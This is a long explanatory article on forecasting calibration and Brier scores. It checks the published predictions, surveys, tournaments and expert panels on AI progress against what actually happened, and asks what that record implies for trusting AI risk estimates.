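# How well AI researchers have predicted AI progress, and what that says about their risk estimates

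## What calibration is, and how well experts forecast in other fields

Many of the researchers who build or study artificial intelligence have made a catastrophe estimate, which is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some think the disaster very unlikely, and others put the probability close to 50%. Nobody can score these estimates, because the event happens at most once and extinction would leave no one to do the scoring. But the same people have also made predictions about AI whose outcomes are now known. Can their accuracy on those predictions show whose catastrophe estimates to trust? Psychologists have collected and scored expert forecasts since the 1980s, mostly about politics and economics. Their work provides methods for measuring accuracy and a rough idea of how accurate to expect experts to be.

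### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events she gives a 30% chance will happen. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, because a meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain on a day that stays dry may still have been right. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

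A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. The base rate, meaning the share of cases in a group in which the event happens, is then 30%. Anna knows only the base rate, so she gives every event a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Ben gives 90% to 20 of the events, of which 18 happen, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Clara sorts the events as Ben does but overconfidently gives 100% to the 20 and 0% to the 80.

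The Brier score puts both abilities into one number. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The calibration error is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall base rate. Ben's discrimination is 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.30)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.30)² = 0.09. The last part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three people, because it depends only on the questions.

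| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 20, 15% on 80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Clara | 100% on 20, 0% on 80 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Clara's forecasts are more useful than Anna's, even though Clara is less well calibrated. The economics writer Decker (2026) makes the same criticism of calibration in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, using an example from sport. Someone who gives every team a 50% chance in every match is perfectly calibrated, because there is a loser for every winner.

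The last part of the formula can also make scores misleading. On questions where only one event in 100 happens, a person who answers 1% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks very good but takes no skill. Scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with those of other forecasters, or of a simple rule, on the same questions.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known comparison of this kind and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Over two decades he asked them for probabilities on subjects inside and outside their own fields, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes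 a typical question in which the expert spread ten points among three outcomes: a government loses ground at the next election, keeps its position or strengthens it. Tetlock, writing with the journalist Dan Gardner, puts the total at about 28,000 predictions, probably because they count the three probabilities given for each question as one prediction.

The experts did little or no better than well-informed non-experts, and neither group did well against simple statistical rules. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that when outcomes were sorted into "better", "same" and "worse", forecasters frequently did worse than a person who gave each a one-third probability. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the average expert slightly above random guessing and slightly below a rule that predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed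 all of the human forecasters.

Knowledge did help. A group of Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people with little knowledge of the subject, did far worse than the experts. But Gardner and Tetlock think the gains level off at about the knowledge of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or a professorship adds almost nothing beyond that.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to settle a dispute between experts by looking at their credentials. Neither qualifications nor political ideology nor access to classified information separated the better forecasters from the worse. Style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing: they apply a favourite theory across many subjects, and they are quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. "Foxes" draw on many sources, change direction in mid-argument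 and are content with "maybe". The foxes forecast better. Random guessing would have beaten the hedgehogs soundly, whereas the foxes beat it and, on Gardner and Tetlock's telling, sometimes beat the extrapolation rule as well. (Tschoegl and Armstrong are less generous and have neither group beating simple rules.)

According to the review, Tetlock was able to push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than one, so the foxes' open-mindedness made them less consistent. It also reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was close to the average of the foxes', apparently because the hedgehogs erred in all directions and their errors largely cancelled. A survey average may therefore be decent even when many respondents are poor forecasters, but it doesn't help identify which of them forecast well.

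Tetlock also recorded how experts responded when they were wrong. Some argued that the event had almost happened, and others that it had not happened *yet*. The second defence matters for predictions about technology because a forecaster can nearly always push the predicted date back.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's study design made experts look worse than they should have against random guessing. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Caplan's point was that the questions were hard and the answer options were all sensible, so a random guesser could never pick something absurd, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. With some easy questions included, the experts would have clearly beaten chance. That seems right, and it means the study does not show that experts are ignorant. But the objection is a weaker defence of their poor results against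 the extrapolation rule, which Collins considers the fairer benchmark. It also doesn't help much in deciding which experts to trust, because they seldom disagree over easy questions.

Tetlock and Gardner reject the "populist know-nothingism" that some readers took from the book. They point out that the experts were making subjective judgments alone, which is hardly the best way to forecast. In 2011, nobody knew how much better people could do under better conditions.

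### Superforecasters, and the problem of long horizons

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions that would be settled in more than a month but less than a year. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

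The tournament's main addition to the earlier work was evidence that some people forecast better than others and continue to do so. One of the researchers reports in Scientific American that a record of about twenty questions was enough for the team to give good forecasters more weight. Tetlock called the best of them superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record rather than knowledge of a subject. So a track record, even a short one, shows whose forecasts to trust on the same kind of question.

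Superforecasters do better than ordinary forecasters, but the size of their advantage is easy to overstate. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives figures from ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasters on which perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary forecaster 62.8, so both are closer to 50 than to 100. These figures convert to Brier scores of roughly 0.10 and 0.14.

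The other limit is the horizon of under a year. Catastrophe estimates reach decades ahead, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 set out partly to learn whether short-range accuracy is linked to long-range forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Most old forecasts are too vague to score, even though their dates have passed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody wrote down how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

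In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues, including Christopher Karvetski and Ville Satopää, scored some long-range forecasts that did not have this defect. The forecasts extended up to 25 years ahead and covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists did better than well-informed generalists on nuclear proliferation, but not on borders. A possible reason is that a weapons programme takes many years and leaves traces that a specialist knows how to read, while borders tend to move in sudden political crises. The results show that expertise sometimes helps at long range but not always, though two subjects are very little to go on when judging a third.

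### A million resolved questions

Tetlock's experts worked alone, but a team at Tel Aviv University tested how well large crowds forecast together, and published the study in PNAS in October 2026. The preprint, *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, 2026), uses about a million questions whose answers are now known. They came from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet money on events; Manifold, where they bet play money; and Metaculus, where they enter probabilities directly. The questions covered twelve subject areas, with forecast horizons from hours to years.

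Overall the calibration was excellent, with events given a probability of p% happening about p% of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, reports that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to arrive. Accuracy kept rising after that, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that would not, so the crowd began somewhat like Anna above and became more like Ben.

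The good average hid consistent errors within subjects. The platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. Technology is the most relevant of these categories to AI forecasts, but it covers far more than AI, so the finding is weak evidence about AI questions in particular. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and likewise found that calibration varies with the subject and with the time left before a contract resolves.

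The Tel Aviv team made more modest claims about the result in the published version than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people assume. In the published summary, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, they claimed only that the forecasts contain meaningful information, and warned that these give no certainty about individual events. Decker thought even the modest claim was beside the point, for the reason that Anna illustrates, and compared the markets' Brier scores with those of rival forecasts. The markets consistently beat every rival except sports betting, which is itself a market.

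### When expert judgment is good

Meteorologists and professional bridge players are among the best-calibrated groups that researchers have studied, while the forecasts of Tetlock's political experts were close to guesswork. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau examined why some kinds of experts do better than others. He found good performance among livestock judges, chess masters, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. He attributed the difference more to the task than to the person. Experts do well when they face the same problem repeatedly, soon find out whether they were right, and judge things rather than human behaviour.

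Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying the intuitions of experienced firefighters, started from opposing views of expert intuition but reached a similar answer. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regularities a person can learn, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence doesn't show that either requirement is met. They added that skill is often uneven, so the same professional may have excellent judgment in one part of the job and none in another.

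The organisers of the forecasting tournaments deliberately met the second requirement. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, they rewarded accuracy, let people revise their probabilities as often as they liked and gave them quick feedback once each question had an answer. AI research meets the requirement in part. Researchers who train models learn within days or weeks whether a hunch about an experiment was right, and they do this hundreds of times. But they may see the outcomes of only three or four ten-year predictions in a career, and by the time the first outcome is known, the methods the prediction was about may no longer be in use.

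## Published predictions and the 2016 survey, checked against what happened

Scientists and writers have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. The best-known study of these predictions concluded, because of a misread spreadsheet, that experts predict no differently from anyone else. People still cite that conclusion.

### 95 predictions of human-level AI

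Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 were timeline predictions, which gave a date for AI that matches people across most or all mental work. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But many predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" in that range. That range suits a predictor because it is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during the predictor's career. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and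 from past failures.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, later noticed that the public dataset had no column for who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column recording how each person had arrived at a date. The entry "expert authority" covered experts who gave a date without reasons, and also non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. The counts match exactly, since 62 predictions have the entry and 33 do not, and Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter had been counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups.

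Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions from researchers working on human-level AI, 47% of futurists' predictions, 27% of other AI researchers' and 13% of everyone else's. Half of the dates in that last group were more than 75 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference between the groups also doesn't show that any of them is right, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* puts the effect of this kind of selection at around two decades.

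The predictions still disagree widely after the correction, so many of them must be badly wrong. The early failures also remain, but they don't give a failure rate, because by 2012 only predictions with early dates could have failed. The claim that experts add nothing no longer holds, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, repeats it without the correction.

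### The 2016 survey, marked in 2023

The organisers of a survey can choose who answers and define what counts as success. In 2016 Grace and four colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Besides human-level AI, they asked about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording of the questions. Each person saw only four tasks, so the median for a typical task comes from about twenty answers.

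Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, using the answers from the researchers who had named years. Because "feasible" allowed a lab one year to build the system, he used the chances these researchers had given for five and a half years. He estimated that they expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had publicly managed 10.

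Even with a good total, the researchers might have expected the wrong nine tasks. The Brier score measures accuracy task by task, averaging the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about, and rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%.

| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of squared errors |
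|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

The researchers' forecasts scored 0.2125 (6.80 divided by 32), where lower is better. Answering 50% for every task would have scored 0.25. Giving every task the share that AI eventually managed, 10 out of 32, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' score, but nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore also shuffled the same forecasts among the tasks at random, which scored 0.31. That one shuffle was unlucky, since the average over all such shuffles is about 0.27, but even the average is clearly worse than the researchers' score. So the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. AI had managed half of the eight tasks they gave at least an even chance, and a quarter of the others.

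Levermore thinks his rounding is unfair to the researchers. For writing simple Python code, they gave a 10% chance of success within three years and a 50% chance within ten. A straight line between those points gives about a 24% chance at five and a half years. He counted it as 10%, which raised the penalty for that task from 0.57 to 0.81 when AI succeeded. Across the whole list, the rounding lowers the number of successes the researchers seem to have expected from 9 to 6.8. But it improves their score on most of the tasks that AI had not managed. Using straight lines throughout gives a score of 0.216, so the rounding makes little difference overall.

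The verdicts matter more. Levermore himself thought the true number of successes could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The main table in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a separate marking by the blogger Scott Alexander in 2023, has 11. The extra success is writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. Changing that verdict moves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, which is worse than the 0.23 from giving every milestone the new overall success rate as its probability. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent about whether AI could yet transcribe speech as well as a person.

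Some predictions may have been counted as misses even though AI was capable of the task. The researchers were 90% confident that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and both markers counted this as a miss. But the question was whether a top lab could do it, and perhaps none cared to try.

### The same questions in 2022

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he looked at the next survey, in which 738 researchers answered the same questions in the summer of 2022. When he checked their answers, he counted nine tasks that AI had achieved earlier than the median forecast and none that were late. This tally makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest median date was 2024 and no task could yet have been late. But the researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon, which is stronger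 evidence against their forecasts.

AI had already done some of those tasks when the survey went out. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the median researcher expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, since it would be odd to ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain the median forecasts of four to ten years for the five tasks that, by Alexander's count, ChatGPT achieved within months of the survey.

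Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, regardless of when they are asked. Someone who had a firm date in mind would give the same date in 2016 and 2022, while someone who always says "about six years" would give a date six years later in the second survey. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between these two cases. If he is right, the 2016 group succeeded partly by luck, because a standard answer of five to ten years happened to suit many of the tasks in 2016 but no longer did in 2022.

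A third survey was run in October 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. The forecast dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average. The date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved much further. The pooled forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents also gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Different people answered each time, but a thirteen-year shift in a single year means that at least one of the last two forecasts was far off.

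### Ten years on

In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for 28 of the 32 tasks was ten years or less, so all 28 dates had passed by mid-2026. If we again read the chances off straight lines, the researchers expected about 18 of those 28 tasks to be feasible by then.

Levermore judged that AI could already do ten of the 28 tasks by February 2023. It could sort unfamiliar objects into groups, make video of a scene from a new angle, transcribe speech, learn to sort long lists, write simple Python code, answer three kinds of factual question, explain its moves in a game and win at poker. Accepting Alexander's verdict on the school essay would make eleven. The other 17 are undecided. Levermore and Alexander both counted them as failures in early 2023, but AI has changed too much since then for those verdicts to stand. They include the three robotics tasks, six of the seven game-playing tasks,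 translation, telephone banking and writing a hit song. About seven of the 17 would have to be feasible by now for the researchers' predicted total to be correct.

Levermore found that by early 2023 AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The table compares some of the median dates Alexander lists from 2016 and 2022.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Status in early 2023 | Date given in 2022 |
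|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | Achieved | 2025 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Achieved | 2027 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | Disputed | 2025 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | Not achieved | 2027 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | Not achieved | 2027 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | Not achieved | 2032 |
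| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | Not achieved | 2027 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Not achieved | 2037 |

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry about 45 years before AI could do publishable mathematics, but robots took longer than predicted to fold laundry, and AI did publishable mathematics decades earlier than predicted.

The 2016 survey's median forecast was 35 years for matching the top entrants in the Putnam, a contest that even the best young mathematicians find difficult, and 50 years for proving theorems. Researchers who estimated probabilities instead of years gave each task a 5% chance by 2026. The 2022 group came much closer on both, but the 2024 group was far off on a harder task. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, which included a question about solving a major open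 problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer, given in December 2024, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to a Millennium Prize problem. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the computer-checked proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. A strict marker might still not count the theorems task as done, because it required the machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and a famous open problem has already been stated. A Putnam result would settle the other task directly. But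 by September AI was scoring 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, so the Putnam is very unlikely to be too hard for it.

A distinction Armstrong and Sotala drew in 2012 may help explain the size of these errors. They argued that people can estimate fairly well how long a job will take if it only needs more work, but not when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians rarely even try to predict when a major problem will be solved. Todd made a similar assumption about AI when he gave a solution to a Millennium-type problem a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights.

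### How the wording moved the dates

The researchers' forecasts would be hard to judge even with a perfect record of outcomes, because they depended on how the organisers worded the question. Researchers who answered in years gave AI an even chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years, while those who answered in probabilities gave it a 27.5% chance. Added up over all 28 tasks due by mid-2026, the first wording implies about 18 successes and the second about 13. So far, 11 tasks are probable successes and 17 are undecided. If the final count falls between those two totals, the 2016 researchers will have been too optimistic on the first wording and too pessimistic on the second.

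Researchers' predictions about human-level AI differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. In 2016 the organisers asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 50% chance within 40 years. They asked others when machines would be able to do several occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then all occupations. For all occupations, the median estimate was a 50% chance within 90 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for jobs should not be later. Among researchers who gave chances for fixed dates, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs.

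The gap did not close as AI improved. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks by 2047 and all jobs by 2116. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the two questions and used the median forecast rather than the mean, which gave 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. Instead of giving a single date, he would prefer to say that the researchers think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He also found that people quote the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the date for jobs.

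Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought about the question before. Someone who has spent years on computer vision or robot arms has no particular reason to have a view on when machines will do everything, and may make one up on the spot. That would fit the size of the effects, since asking for chances instead of years usually moved the date for a narrow task by ten years or less, while asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the date for human-level AI by fifty years or more.

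## Tournaments and panels in which forecasts were scored

Two people who scored the 2016 survey's forecasts disagreed about whether AI could write a good school essay, and that one judgement determined whether the researchers had beaten a simple rule. The organisers of forecasting tournaments try to avoid such disputes by specifying exactly what will count as a yes before anyone answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that if a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been more accurate.

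Survey respondents usually get a flat fee or nothing, so answering carelessly doesn't reduce what they earn. Tournament organisers add prizes based on a scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which people do best on average by giving the probability they believe. They also put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public to compare the groups' scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

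The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts in subjects such as AI or climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of work in four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

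Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
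| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but both were much worse than answering 50% every time. Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' figures give a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' give 0.82, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time (lower is better).

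Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The climate questions partly offset the experts' lead on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

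The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and in AI that optimism happened to be right. Or perhaps the AI experts knew more. The tournament can't show which explanation is correct, because the four AI outcomes all resulted from the same few years of progress in language models and are closer to one test than to four. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so neither group could score much better than the other on them.

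The participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical member scored about as well as a participant at the third percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock found much the same for political experts. Taking the median of the forecasts on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

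### A panel that answers every month

The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry workers, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

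People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who took part. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, the medians hardly changed.

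Because the same people stay on the panel, the organisers can see who changes their mind. Sarma and colleagues expect this to help separate real changes of view from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a first example. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

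The median expert has mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. In the table, LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. The time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
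| FrontierMath, best score | 31% by end of 2025, 55% by end of 2027, 75% by end of 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solution published in September 2026 |

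The first FrontierMath miss was mild. Besides a median, each expert gave a score they thought AI had a 25% chance of exceeding. For the end of 2025 that score was typically 41%, and AI scored 40%. For the end of 2030 it was typically 93%, and AI passed that more than four years early.

However, the 94% is a score on a corrected version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the research organisation behind the benchmark released this version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The aggregator Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board. The best comparison from before the correction is the 50% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which was already close to the experts' median for the end of 2027. Part of the later jump must come from the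 correction, but this is a weak defence of the forecasts, because it also means that the scores the experts started from understated what models could already do. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was reporting 98% on an even harder set of FrontierMath problems.

The programming result looks worse for the panel than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the experts' 2030 figure just after they had given it. A reader pointed out underneath that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had solved one each when the experts answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so the experts were wrong by three. (Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which may come from a different set of problems.)

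Most of the growth in time horizon that the experts expected by December happened while the survey was still open. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Three days before it closed, METR published the 3.1-hour result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Millennium Prize forecasts reflect judgments about the prize rules as well as about mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many panellists who gave low chances noted that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award. They thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Others doubted that current AI methods could produce the conceptual breakthroughs they thought were needed. Panellists who gave high chances often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said his company was close to solving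 one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Sceptics mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. Twenty months after the statement, a different company published a solution to Navier–Stokes.

### Todd's comparison

LEAP does not appear to have published overall accuracy scores yet. The widest comparison is by Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and scores his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has a stake in the results.

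Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd also checks five of his own forecasts, and finds that three were inside the range he gave and two were much too low.

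He offers two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points, although a score that doubles at regular intervals would go from 10% to 20% in the same time.

As with Alexander's tally for the 2022 survey, a comparison made before the forecasts come due will find more underestimates than overestimates, because nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high until 2030 is over. LEAP's experts also expect driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024, and that forecast could still prove far too high.

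### Forecasts for a single year

An AI Digest survey asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025, so all of its main questions about benchmarks and revenue have passed their resolution date. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. They were self-selected, and most were junior and had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or on X. About a quarter had no professional or academic experience in AI, and only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

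| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
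| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

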